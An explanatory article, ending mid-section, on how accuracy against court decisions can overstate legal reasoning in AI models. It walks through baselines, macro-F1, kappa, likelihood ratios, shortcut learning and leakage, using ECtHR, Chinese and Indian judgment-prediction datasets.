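# When agreement with expert decisions is mistaken for sound reasoning in AI systems

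## What does agreement with experts measure?

AI systems that advise on law, medicine and other expert work usually learn to reproduce expert labels, meaning recorded decisions such as a verdict or a diagnosis. Developers then report how often the system's answers match those labels. Sound reasoning sometimes explains a high match rate and is easy to assume, but a model can also match the experts because the text it reads contains traces of their decision, because one answer is right most of the time, or because it follows a different rule that gives the same result in ordinary cases. Researchers have measured this problem most directly in legal judgment prediction, where a model has to name a court's decision from a text about the case.

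Should a lawyer with a case before the US Supreme Court rely on the advice of a program that correctly predicts most of the court's decisions? In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) built such a program, a language model based on the court's roughly one thousand cases since 2010, using the lower court's ruling, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument. For the term that began in October 2024, the model predicted 82% of outcomes correctly, compared with 76% for a website that pools human predictions. Most recent terms have fifty to sixty cases, so the gap is about three cases. The humans did better on the votes of individual justices, predicting 80% correctly compared with the model's 74%.

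What the lawyer can conclude from the 82% depends on what she wants from the program. Medvedeva and McBride (2023) point out in *Legal Judgment Prediction* that lawyers seldom answer just "win" or "lose". Lawyers also warn that the law may change, that the court may not accept the client's account, or that new issues may come up at the hearing. An adviser who can say which of these matters in a given case has to understand what the result depends on. A percentage of matches does not show whether the program understands this.

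### Scoring a model against experts

Each training example pairs a text about a case with the label for that case. Training adjusts the model's weights until its answers on those texts come close to the labels. Nobody has to write the law into the model. It learns whatever patterns in the text correlate with the labels, whether or not a judge would recognise them as reasons.

A model could do well on its training cases by memorising them, so developers hold some cases back and score the model on those. How they choose the held-out cases affects the score. Most studies choose them at random, and Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, call the usual figure of about 80 percent correct overly optimistic, partly for this reason. Scores fall when the test cases come from later years than the training cases, perhaps because courts change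 how they read the law. Stiglitz therefore tests only on a term that comes after the training cases. A single judgment of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers, may settle several claims, so Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, kept all the claims from each judgment together, in either the training cases or the held-out cases.

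Accuracy is the share of held-out cases in which the model's answer equals the label. If a tribunal dismissed 80 of 100 employment claims, a program that always answered "dismissed" would have an accuracy of 80% without reading any of them. Researchers call the score earned by always giving the most common answer the majority baseline, and an accuracy figure means little without it. In *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026), language models sorted Lithuanian court decisions by subject area. The largest category covered 59% of the documents, and five of the seven models in the main group scored below that baseline.

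Now take a second invented model that does read the claims. It gets 65 of the 80 dismissals right and 15 of the 20 upheld claims. Its accuracy is also 80%, though it is plainly the more useful of the two. Macro-F1 brings out the difference by scoring each outcome separately. The second model answered "upheld" 30 times and was right 15 times, which gives a precision of 0.50. It found 15 of the 20 upheld claims, which gives a recall of 0.75. The F1 score combines them:

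F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60

The same calculation for "dismissed" gives an F1 of 0.87. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, 0.73, so the rare outcome counts as much as the common one. The program that always answers "dismissed" has an F1 of 0.89 for dismissals and 0 for upheld claims, so its macro-F1 is 0.44. Watson and colleagues use macro-F1 because their outcomes are uneven. About 49% of claims failed, 40% succeeded and 12% ended in some other way, such as an order to submit more evidence.

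Another correction asks how often the model and the experts would agree by luck, given how often each of them uses each answer. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of chance-corrected agreement, is

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The second model answers "dismissed" in 70% of cases and the tribunal in 80%. If their answers were independent, they would agree in 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.62 of cases. Observed agreement is 0.80, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.47. For the program that always gives the same answer, expected and observed agreement are both 0.80, so kappa is zero.

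| Invented model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "dismissed" | 80% | 0.44 | 0 |
| Right on 65 of 80 dismissals and 15 of 20 upheld claims | 80% | 0.73 | 0.47 |

*A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) reports a model that correctly predicted 70.2% of the US Supreme Court's decisions over nearly two centuries. The court did not reverse in about 60% of the cases, so a program that always answered "not reversed" would have been right about 60% of the time. The model found only half of the reversals. Its published precision and recall imply a macro-F1 of 0.67 and a kappa of about 0.35, which show real skill, but less than the 70.2% accuracy suggests.

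Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but not for agreement reached in the wrong way. One of Ovcharov's tasks was to tell Dutch court judgments from the advisory opinions that a legal officer, the Procurator General, writes for the Supreme Court. Ovcharov ran a keyword scan, with no AI model, that looked for the name of either document type in the first 1,500 characters and returned it as the answer if it found one. The scan scored 96% against a majority baseline of 50%, with a kappa of 0.93. The task concerned the type of document and not who won, so it doesn't test legal judgment, but it shows that a method can score almost perfectly on a chance-corrected measure without any reasoning.

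### Three claims that rest on one score

People cite a figure like 82% agreement with experts in support of three claims that need different evidence: that the model matches past decisions, that it will match future ones, and that it decides on proper grounds.

A held-out score directly supports the claim about past decisions, at least for cases similar to those in the test. That can be all a user wants. For instance, legal scholars in the Netherlands wanted to know how often courts evict tenants, and had been reading the judgments one by one. Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues tried to automate this work in *Automatically identifying eviction cases and outcomes within case law of Dutch Courts* (2021). They searched the final part of each judgment for the Dutch words for "cancellation", "eviction" and "leave", in any form, and counted the case as an eviction if any of them appeared. This gave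 the right outcome in 86% of 912 judgments. But it wrongly counted 103 of the 292 judgments without an eviction order as evictions, because a sentence explaining that eviction is unnecessary also contains the word. A trained model did better, with 92% correct on 350 judgments.

A search for three words agreed with Dutch judges more often than Stiglitz's model agreed with the US Supreme Court. This doesn't show that the search was better at legal reasoning, because the text it searched included the ruling.

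In *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2022) proposed separate names for three tasks that researchers had all been calling prediction. Outcome identification means extracting the decision from the full text of a judgment, as in the eviction study. Outcome-based judgement categorisation, or outcome classification for short, means working out the decision from text written after it was made, typically the court's own account of the facts, without the passage that announces the result. Outcome forecasting means working out the decision from documents that existed before the court made it. Stiglitz's model does this, because it uses only information about a case that was available by the end of oral argument.

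Only forecasting directly tests the claim about future cases, and it is rare. Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers on legal judgment prediction and found only 12 with data suited to forecasting. Part of the problem is that "predict" means different things in the two fields. In machine learning, a model predicts a label when it assigns one to an example it has not seen, even if the event is long past, whereas lawyers use the word for events that have not happened yet. Medvedeva and McBride point out that a lawyer can learn the outcome of a decided case by reading the judgment.

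Accurate forecasts don't show that a model relies on proper grounds, because it can predict a decision well while ignoring both the facts that matter and the rule that links them to the result. Stiglitz's own model, for example, picked up the pattern that when Justice Sotomayor criticises the side defending the lower court's ruling at oral argument, Justice Thomas tends to favour overturning that ruling. This pattern is a good basis for a bet, but a judge could not put it in an opinion, and the lawyer could not put it in a brief. It may be enough for her if she only wants odds for a settlement, but it is of very little use if she wants to know which fact to prove.

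Judges make mistakes and disagree with one another, so a model that applied the law correctly would sometimes decide differently from them and be scored lower for it. Agreement can therefore understate the quality of a model's reasoning as well as overstate it.

Researchers have mostly not tested the reasons behind models' decisions. *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models*, which covers legal uses, found that 23 of 24 studies of judgment prediction gave the model a classification task, usually a choice between two verdicts. Six also gave it a task that involved reasoning.

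### Shortcuts and information leakage

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the data but is not a proper basis for the decision. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse shown in Berlin in the early 1900s that answered sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer. The horse had been reacting to small involuntary movements of the people in front of it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen described a similar problem in language models in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). Models that seemed able to judge whether one sentence follows from another relied on crude cues in sentence form and failed on examples designed to make those cues misleading. Geirhos and colleagues gave the general pattern its current name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

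Information leakage occurs when a model's input contains information that would not exist at the time someone intends to use the model. Whether a document leaks information therefore depends on the user. The European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights, publishes summaries of some pending cases. An applicant whose case is under way can feed that summary to a model, but someone still deciding whether to apply has no such summary, as Medvedeva and McBride note. Testing a model on the summaries would therefore overstate how well it works for that person.

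Leakage and shortcuts often occur together, but either can occur alone. If the text of a judgment contains the words "the claim succeeds", a model that relies on them is using leaked information as a shortcut. The pattern in Justice Thomas's votes is a shortcut without leakage, because anyone can observe it before the ruling. Leakage can also occur without a shortcut. Watson and colleagues include a finding that a party "failed to establish" an allegation among the phrases that give an outcome away. Such a finding is a proper ground for dismissing a claim, but the tribunal makes and records it only after hearing the evidence.

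Distinguishing leakage from shortcuts matters in practice because switching to documents written before the decision removes leakage but not the shortcuts that those documents also contain.

### How much evidence a match provides

We can calculate how strongly agreement supports the claim about proper grounds. All the figures that follow are invented. Suppose the lawyer's program is either a sound reasoner, which matches the experts in 85% of cases, or a shortcut user, which matches them in 80%. She tests it on 100 random cases and counts 83 matches.

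The likelihood ratio compares how probable that result is under each hypothesis. A sound reasoner produces each match with probability 0.85 and each miss with probability 0.15, while for a shortcut user the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20. The number of ways to arrange 83 matches among 100 cases is the same for both and cancels out, which leaves

(0.85 / 0.80)⁸³ × (0.15 / 0.20)¹⁷ ≈ 153 × 0.0075 ≈ 1.15

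The result is only 1.15 times as probable if the program reasons soundly as if it doesn't. If the lawyer began by thinking the two equally likely, she should now put the chance that it reasons soundly at about 54%, so the hundred cases have barely changed her estimate. Even 85 matches, the average for a sound reasoner, would give a ratio of only 2.3.

Suppose she then finds ten cases in which the shortcut points one way and the legal rule the other. The sound reasoner still matches the experts 85% of the time. The shortcut user now matches them only 20% of the time. The program gets eight of the ten right:

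(0.85 / 0.20)⁸ × (0.15 / 0.80)² ≈ 106,000 × 0.035 ≈ 3,700

The evidence from ten well-chosen cases favours sound reasoning by a factor of several thousand. Getting equally strong evidence from random cases would take nearly a thousand of them, with the program matching the experts' decisions in 85%.

This happens because the overall score combines the few cases where the shortcut and the rule conflict with the many where they agree. Assume that the shortcut user does as well as the sound reasoner wherever the shortcut and the rule agree. An overall score of 80% then means that the two conflict in only one case out of thirteen, since 12/13 × 85% + 1/13 × 20% = 80%. A random sample of 100 would contain about seven or eight such cases, and the two programs would be expected to do equally well on the rest.

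The calculation assumes that the lawyer has only two possibilities to consider and knows what the shortcut is. A program using a different shortcut that agrees with the rule on her ten cases would also pass. She also has to know the rule well enough to find or write cases where the rule and the shortcut give different answers. Researchers write such cases when they build targeted test sets, where a model can answer each case correctly only if it has learned one particular condition of the rule.

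## Why did predicting court decisions look almost solved?

Researchers have built statistical models of court decisions since the 1950s. For decades these models relied on hand-coded variables, such as the nature of the crime or each judge's policy preferences. In 2004, a statistical model correctly predicted 75% of US Supreme Court cases, while leading academics managed 59%, according to Legal Futures' *The robot judge*. In 2016, a model achieved a similar score using only the text of published judgments, which meant that any court with an online archive could supply training data. Within two years, the largest dataset had grown from hundreds of cases to millions, and one group had reported 99% accuracy. The models from this period are now obsolete, but researchers still use some of the datasets.

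### The 2016 study

*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) used 584 of the court's cases. Of the articles in the European Convention on Human Rights, 250 cases concerned Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, 80 concerned Article 6, the right to a fair trial, and 254 concerned Article 8, which covers private and family life. For each article, the researchers took every usable English-language case with the rarer outcome and randomly selected an equal number with the other outcome. Half the cases were therefore violations, so always predicting the same outcome would have been right 50% of the time.

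ECtHR judgments follow a fixed order. "Procedure" covers how the application reached the court, and "Circumstances" describes what happened to the applicant. "Relevant law" lists the relevant domestic and international provisions. "The law" contains the parties' arguments and the court's reasoning, and the operative provisions at the end state the result. The researchers removed the operative provisions and trained separate models on the other sections.

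The researchers deleted very common words, listed the 2,000 most frequent sequences of one to four words, such as "police officer" or "ill treatment", and recorded how often each one occurred in each case. This turned a case into a list of 2,000 numbers, without grammar or any word order beyond those short sequences. The researchers also grouped sequences that tended to occur in the same cases into 30 "topics", one of which contained "prison", "overcrowding" and "food".

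The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here x₁ is the frequency of the first sequence or topic, w₁ is the weight the model has learned for it, and b is a constant. A positive score means "violation" and a negative one "no violation". Anyone can inspect the weights. For Article 3, the topic about prison conditions had a weight of +11.7, and a topic about the length of prison sentences had a weight of −17.4. This fits the case law, since the court does not usually treat a long prison sentence as inhuman in itself.

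To test the models, the researchers divided the cases at random into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021) describes a split by date as more realistic. The accuracies were:

| Text given to the model | Article 3 | Article 6 | Article 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | 67% | 81% | 71% | 73% |
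| Circumstances | 68% | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| Relevant law | 68% | 78% | 72% | 73% |
| Circumstances and relevant law | 70% | 80% | 68% | 73% |
| The law | 56% | 68% | 62% | 62% |
| Full text without the result | 70% | 82% | 72% | 75% |
| Topics | 78% | 81% | 76% | 78% |
| Topics and circumstances | 75% | 84% | 78% | 79% |

The famous 79%, at the bottom right, is an average that gives the 80 fair-trial cases as much total weight as the 254 private-life cases. If every case counted equally, it would be about 78%. The fair-trial figure is also the least reliable, because each test set contained only eight cases.

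Aletras and colleagues suggested that such a system could help lawyers spot patterns and help the court deal first with likely violations. They also saw some support for legal realism in the finding that "Circumstances" predicted outcomes better than "The law". Legal realists hold that judges respond mainly to the facts, while legal formalists hold that judges reach decisions by applying rules.

This is hard to accept because, in their own table, the "Procedure" section predicted outcomes almost as well as the facts did (73% against 76%). That section gives general details such as the applicant's name, the country and the route the case took through the courts, none of which is a reason to find that someone was tortured.

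Another possible explanation for the low score for "The law" is that the section was missing from 162 of the 250 Article 3 cases, so the score may reflect gaps in the data more than how judges think. The researchers attributed the missing sections to applications that the court had rejected as inadmissible, which counted as non-violations. But only 125 of the Article 3 cases were non-violations, so at least 37 of the missing sections belonged to cases that the applicant won.

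### How the press told it

The method classified outcomes rather than forecasting them, because the text it used came from the judgments themselves. The University of Pennsylvania's *AI Predicts Human Rights Trial Outcomes, According to Penn, UCL, Sheffield Study* nevertheless called it the first to "forecast" the outcomes of a major international court.

Newspapers went further, and The Independent's *Robot judges could soon be helping with court cases* described an "AI judge" that considered legal evidence and ethical questions and agreed with the real judges "in almost every case". The program counted phrases and got about one case in five wrong. UK Human Rights Blog (2017) introduced the study as "proof of concept" for the idea that computers could take over lawyers' work.

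Some specialists were less impressed. SCL (2016), a British society for technology lawyers, complained within a day that the mainstream media had "predictably oversimplified" the study. In *Legal Cases*, Bench-Capon replied on behalf of an older tradition that programs legal arguments explicitly. He wrote that prediction programs had long been stuck at around 80% accuracy, and that nobody would accept a court that decided 20% of its cases wrongly.

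The researchers themselves were fairly careful. In the universities' press release, *AI predicts outcomes of human rights trials* (2016), Aletras said he did not see AI replacing judges or lawyers. His co-author Lampos said they would ideally have tested the method on the applications people send to the court, but had no access to them.

### The objection to the data

PeerJ's *Review History* shows that, before the paper came out, a legal reviewer objected that the study linked outcomes to the facts "as described in the judgement", which are not the same as the facts of the case. Judges and court staff already have a view of who should win when they write that description, and it's normal for them to stress what matters to the result. The model also can't make its prediction until the judgment exists. The same reviewer asked why there were only 80 fair-trial cases when a basic search suggested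 that the method should yield at least 1,800.

In the published paper, Aletras and colleagues acknowledge that the court may have tailored its account of the facts to fit the outcome, and call that account a "crude" proxy for the applications and briefs. They give three reasons to think the distortion is limited. The ECtHR has little power to investigate and mostly takes its facts from national courts, it has to present its summaries as neutral, and the parties usually argue about what the facts mean in law rather than what happened.

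These are decent reasons to doubt that the court slants its summaries on purpose, but they don't address the reviewer's concern about ordinary good drafting. If a case depends on whether the police delayed a prisoner's medical examination, even an honest judge will describe the examination in detail and leave out much of what the prisoner's lawyer originally wrote.

Pasquale and Cashwell brought the objection to a wider audience in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism* (2018). They compared the study to "predicting" whether a judge had cereal for breakfast from a report on what was on the judge's plate at the time. They argued that a real test would use the parties' filings or other material that existed before the judgment. They credited the researchers with disclosing the problem but thought the researchers had done too little to correct the headlines.

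Pasquale and Cashwell also criticized how the cases were selected. In 2015 the court rejected or struck out roughly 83,700 applications and gave 891 judgments on the merits. Many of the rejected applications failed on procedural rules, so the law decided them regardless of how strong their facts were. A dataset that omits most such cases is poorly suited to testing whether facts matter more than law. Aletras and colleagues had also mentioned this selection effect as a reason for caution about their realist reading.

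The study by Aletras and colleagues also contained a plain error. They had removed the operative provisions to keep the result out of the models' input, but Medvedeva and colleagues report that passages in which the court's arguments referred to the outcome remained, which made the scores too high. An earlier model from Medvedeva's group corrected this, covered nine articles and averaged 75%. The four-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of the error, because the articles and cases also changed. The corrected model still used text from finished judgments, so the objection about the facts applies to it too.

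### Larger datasets and higher scores

The next studies addressed the complaint about sample size. Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, released about 11,500 ECtHR cases. They trained on cases up to 2013 and tested on cases from 2014 to 2018, which is a fairer design than a random split. Their best model used BERT, a Google language model that could process only about 500 word pieces at a time. The average case was about 2,500 words long, so they ran BERT on each numbered fact separately and then combined the results.

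The model reached a macro-F1 of 0.82 when predicting whether the court had found any violation. This was well above the 0.72 that a phrase-counting model like the one from 2016 scored on the same test, and the 0.40 from always answering "violation". But the facts again came from the judgments, and *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) later documented artefacts caused by how a similar training set was built.

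Scores were lower on harder questions. When the model had to name the articles violated, its F1 was 0.60, and for articles with fewer than 50 training cases it was 0.09. In a case about a police beating, a related model gave weight to "concussion" and "bruises", which were relevant, but also to "Kharkiv", the city where the beating happened. Chalkidis and colleagues warned that such weights were far from justifications that lawyers could trust.

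*CAIL2018* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) drew on far more data, 2.68 million criminal cases from China. Models read the fact section of each judgment and had to name the charge, the relevant law articles and the prison term. One of the paper's neural networks got 97.6% of charges right.

That accuracy was measured on a lopsided dataset. There were 202 charges, but the ten most common made up 79% of cases and the ten rarest only 0.12%. When recall is averaged across charges, with each charge counted equally, the same network scores 21.4%, which means it missed about four in five cases of a charge on average. A simpler model had a lower accuracy, 94.0%, but an average recall of 56.2%. Someone choosing by accuracy would have picked the network that was much worse at recognising rare charges.

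Xiao and colleagues had also made the task easier by dropping cases with several defendants, as well as charges that appeared fewer than 30 times. *Overview of CAIL2018* (2018) reports that the organisers of a competition based on the dataset ran the final test on 35,922 new documents, which they collected after the contestants had finalised their models. The models could not have memorised these cases, but the facts they were given still came from finished judgments.

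Malik and colleagues released the Indian Legal Documents Corpus (ILDC) in 2021, which made it possible to compare models with legal experts. *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024) describes the corpus as containing 34,816 judgments of the Supreme Court of India from 1947 to 2020. A model reads the judgment without the final decision and predicts whether the court accepted or rejected the appeal. Malik and colleagues' best model was right 78% of the time, compared with 94% for legal experts.

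The experts scored 94% by reading judgments with only the last step removed. A trained reader can usually tell from such a text what the court decided, so the score doesn't measure how well lawyers can foresee decisions. *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain* (2022) mentions that the end of the document is especially helpful for prediction, which makes sense if that is where the court draws its conclusions. The model therefore scored 16 points below the experts on what was largely a reading task.

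Malik and colleagues also tested whether the model and the experts relied on the same passages. The experts had marked the sentences that explained each decision and ranked them by importance in 56 cases, a set that researchers still use, for instance in *Vichara* (2026). Malik and colleagues hid parts of the text to see which passages affected the model's answer. The two selections differed significantly, so there was reason to doubt that the model had reasoned as a lawyer would, even when it predicted the right outcome.

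Other papers reported nearly perfect scores. Şulea and colleagues reported 99% accuracy for French courts in 2017, and Quemy and Wrembel reported 98% for the ECtHR in 2022. Medvedeva and McBride cite both results as examples of why the task may seem solved. In their survey of 171 papers, those that used data suited to forecasting reported much lower scores.

The US Supreme Court model of Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, published in 2017, scored 70.2%, which looked poor beside these figures. But it used no text from the court's opinions. It relied on a database in which legal experts describe each case with some 240 variables, and it used the ones that are in principle known before the decision. The experts fill in the database after the case, so even this is not quite the same as predicting a pending one. Medvedeva and colleagues suggest that the lower score may reflect how much harder forecasting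 is. The comparison can't prove this, because the courts and methods differ too, but the 70% model was doing a different task from a 99% model that reads judgments.

### When the court finds no violation

A model could also score well on finished judgments while failing at what courts are asked to decide. An applicant to the ECtHR claims that a state violated particular articles, and the court accepts or rejects each claim. Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022), in *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, call an accepted claim a positive outcome and a rejected claim a negative outcome.

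Most earlier work did not separate articles on which the applicant lost from articles that nobody had raised. For each article, the label was 1 if the court found a violation and 0 otherwise. A prisoner who complained of torture and lost got a 0 for Article 3, and so did a company that brought a tax dispute and never mentioned torture.

Valvoda and colleagues extracted the claims from the judgments and trained standard models to predict positive and negative outcomes. The best F1 was 0.751 for positive outcomes and 0.101 for negative ones, where random guessing scored 0.111. The best score for positive outcomes came from a model using BERT, and the best for negative outcomes came from the same design using a BERT variant trained on legal text. The model that did best on positive outcomes scored only 0.066 on negative ones.

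A model can score well on violations and still fail on negative outcomes. Suppose 100 cases in a collection involve a claim under Article 3, and the court upholds the claim in 70 of them. A program that answers "violation" whenever the subject of a case is ill-treatment finds all 70 violations and wrongly predicts 30 more. Its precision is 0.70 and its recall is 1, so its F1 for violations is 0.82. Because the program detects only the subject of a case and not the merits of the claim, it never identifies a failed claim, and its F1 for negative outcomes is zero.

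For Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, the standard models failed to identify a single negative outcome correctly, even though the training data contained more negative outcomes (1,197) than positive ones (1,031). A shortage of examples therefore does not explain the failure. Valvoda and colleagues suspect that violations tend to resemble earlier violations, whereas claims often fail because of some detail that sets them apart from the precedents.

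One example is *Wetjen and Others v. Germany*. Religious parents had caned their children, the state placed the children in foster care, and the parents claimed a violation of their right to family life. The court found no violation. The facts closely resemble those of *Shuruk v. Switzerland*, which also involved allegations of abuse, a religious parent and a state deciding where a child should live, but in that case the court did find a violation. A lawyer sees at once that in *Wetjen* the state was protecting the children from the parents who brought the complaint, but the best standard models got the case wrong.

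Valvoda and colleagues then built a model that follows the order of a real case. It first estimates the probability that the applicant claimed an article, then the probability that the court upheld the claim:

P(negative outcome) = P(claimed) × (1 − P(violation, given that it was claimed))

This raised the F1 for negative outcomes to 0.240 and led to a correct prediction in *Wetjen*. Valvoda and colleagues explained that claims and violations are both fairly easy to predict, and that the model identified the failed claims from the difference between the two. They therefore did not take the improvement as a sign that the model had learned any law.

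## How does the outcome get into the facts a model reads?

Most of the models described so far read text that a court had published after deciding the case, usually with the result removed. Information about the result can still reach such a model in four ways. Researchers may leave the verdict or the court's reasoning in the text. The court may have written its account of the facts with the decision in mind. The way researchers assemble a dataset may create differences in the text between cases with different outcomes. And a large language model's training data may have included the judgment or commentary on it. These problems need different remedies.

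### Verdicts and reasoning left in the text

Ovcharov's keyword scan, which sorted Dutch documents with 96% accuracy, showed that the text contained the answer but not that AI models were using it. So Ovcharov replaced the names of the document types with a neutral mask and put the same question to the same nine models. The scan's accuracy fell to 51%, about the majority baseline. The worst-affected model fell from 100% to 52%, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost only 0.1 percentage points, so it must have had some other way of recognising a judgment. Before the masking, all nine models had scored about 99% or more, so nobody could have told from those scores which models depended on the printed label.

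A phrase such as "the claim is dismissed" gives away the outcome in the same way, and Watson and colleagues tested how far models rely on such phrases in UK employment cases. In another of Ovcharov's tasks, the models read only the facts section of French decisions and chose among seven possible outcomes. The keyword scan found nothing in these sections that the models could copy. Seven of the models got between 30% and 41% right, while always choosing the most common outcome would have got 32% right. The task may be unusually hard, because 93% of the decisions came from France's highest court, which reviews points of law and does not retry the facts.

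Medvedeva and McBride found in their survey that some systems also receive the court's reasoning. This largely reveals the result, as it did in the Indian judgments that lacked only the final decision.

The outcome can also get into a model's inputs when they aren't text. One model of construction disputes in the survey uses the value of the claim as an input. This could be the sum the claimant asked for, which a lawyer knows at the start, but if it is the sum the court decided on, the model has received part of the decision. Medvedeva and McBride make a similar complaint about a program by Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, who wrote the law on fair trials into a decision tree by hand. The program learned nothing from leaked text, but to get a prediction, the user has to answer questions that only a judge can settle with authority. One such question is whether the defendant had enough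 time to prepare, which may be what the parties are arguing about.

### How a court's facts come to be written

Suppose researchers remove the verdict and the reasoning and keep only the section headed "facts". That section is the product of a long dispute, although its heading suggests a record of what happened.

In an invented case, a man says that police officers beat him after handcuffing him, and the officers say that he fell while resisting arrest. Each side writes an account, reads the other's, and revises its own in reply. Witnesses may change their accounts at the hearing. If the sides still disagree, the court decides which version to accept. It then decides which facts to write down, because it deals only with those that bear on the legal rules it considers relevant. If the man brought his claim too late, for example, the judgment may list the dates of his letters and hardly mention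 his injuries.

Medvedeva and McBride quote Tippett and colleagues, who describe the facts sections of judgments as "highly selective summaries of the original case record" that judges tailor to fit the decision.

Disputes between witnesses are usually over by the time a case reaches the ECtHR, but the selection and wording of the facts still matter. According to *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, by Santosh, Xu and colleagues, court staff draft the facts section while the case is under way and finalise it only after the court has decided. The paper describes some of the patterns that Oana Ichim, one of the researchers and an expert on the court, looked for. States have duties to act, for example to protect people from violence. The court may highlight the national authorities' failures when it means to find that a state neglected such a duty,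 and their efforts to bring the law into line with the Convention when it means to find no violation. It may also stress the details that make a case resemble an earlier one, or set it apart.

A model can learn that judgments tend to find a violation when their facts sections describe many failures by officials. It then predicts the outcome from what the court chose to emphasize, without having to assess whether the failures were serious enough to breach the Convention.

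Readers do not easily notice these traces. In *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon found that people could not classify verdicts accurately from descriptions of the facts alone, whether or not they had legal training. A model trained on thousands of cases may pick up slight differences in wording that someone reading a single case would miss. Slanted drafting may also explain only part of the models' success, and base rates and flaws in the datasets may explain much of the rest. But Medvedeva and colleagues found that models score lower on descriptions written before the decision, so the drafting probably has some effect.

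Researchers still use these sections to test newer systems. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a language model received the facts from the court's own decision in each freedom-of-expression case and had to write a legal assessment and a decision.

### Why the remedy depends on the diagnosis

Critics sometimes describe slanted facts as if researchers had left the verdict in the text. In *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) summarise Medvedeva and McBride's survey as showing that in many cases the papers predict the verdict from a text that includes it. *Will AI transform law?*, a blog post about Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan's paper, calls this "a blatant example of leakage" and says that the model has access to the answer.

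That is true of some of the 171 papers. But Medvedeva and McBride say that most systems rely on the facts section, and many researchers have at least tried to remove the verdict, as Aletras and colleagues did in 2016. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that such studies are no evidence that a system is useful in real cases, and their conclusion holds for both problems.

If a verdict is still in the text, researchers can delete or mask it and rerun the test. But if the court wrote the facts to fit its decision, there is nothing to delete, because every sentence may be true and neutral in tone, and the information lies in which sentences the court chose to include. A developer who took the description by Kapoor and colleagues literally could strip out the verdict, search for leftover phrases, find none, and mistakenly present the score as a forecast. The only real remedy is to use a document that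 existed before the judgment, as Pasquale and Cashwell asked.

Medvedeva and McBride do not object to training a model on judgments. They accept that this extra, imperfect data might improve the model, as long as the test uses only documents that existed before the decision.

### Marks left by assembling the dataset

Santosh, Xu and colleagues found a different problem in the ECtHR dataset that Chalkidis and colleagues had released in 2019. Its training set contained 7,100 cases, half labelled "violation" and half "no violation". Of the 3,549 cases without a violation, 2,608 were inadmissible. The court had refused to examine them, for example because the applicant had missed the deadline or had not first tried the national courts. Such a refusal does not settle whether the state violated anyone's rights, but these cases had the same label as cases in which the court had examined a complaint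 and rejected it.

The two kinds of document also have different layouts. In a full judgment, the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer appear in the "Procedure" section, which the dataset left out. In an inadmissible case, the facts section opens with a stock sentence giving these details, including who represented the applicant. As a result, the word "represented" appeared in 68% of the cases labelled "no violation" and 17% of those labelled "violation".

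Paragraph numbers also revealed the label. Numbering is continuous throughout the document, so in a full judgment the facts start at a higher number because the "Procedure" section comes first. The first number in the text averaged 6.1 in violation cases and 1.8 in the others.

These cues are strong. Imagine a program that answers "no violation" whenever the text contains "represented", and "violation" otherwise. Its accuracy on the training cases would be

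(0.68 × 3,549 + 0.83 × 3,551) / 7,100 ≈ 0.755

So a single word, which has no bearing on human rights, would give the right answer in about three-quarters of cases.

Santosh and colleagues then tested whether a neural network used such cues. They trained a BERT-based model in the ordinary way, and it reached a macro-F1 of 0.812. When they deleted only the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the same model scored 0.512, close to random guessing. A new model trained on cases without paragraph numbers scored 0.827.

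The ordinary model had therefore relied heavily on paragraph numbers that it did not need. Training favours whatever reduces the error fastest, and a low paragraph number is easier to detect than a weak complaint. Someone who saw only the scores of 0.812 and 0.827 would have had no reason to suspect that one model would perform far worse if the paragraphs were renumbered.

The new model still had shortcuts available, since the stock sentence remained. The researchers report that inserting the word "represented" into the facts of a violation case flipped the prediction of trained networks. They also found that small decision trees using single words performed nearly as well as the BERT models.

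A later version of the ECtHR data, part of a collection called LexGLUE, contains only admissible cases, which removes the difference in layout. However, in its training set the court upheld 85% of claims that the right to a fair trial had been violated and 87% of claims about the protection of property. A model can therefore still score well by recognising only the subject of a case. Santosh and colleagues addressed this by also giving the model the articles the applicant had invoked, so that it only had to identify which of those claims the court upheld.

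### Training a model to ignore irrelevant words

The word "represented" is harder to anticipate as something a model might rely on than the length of a text or the country involved, so Santosh and colleagues first needed a way to find such words.

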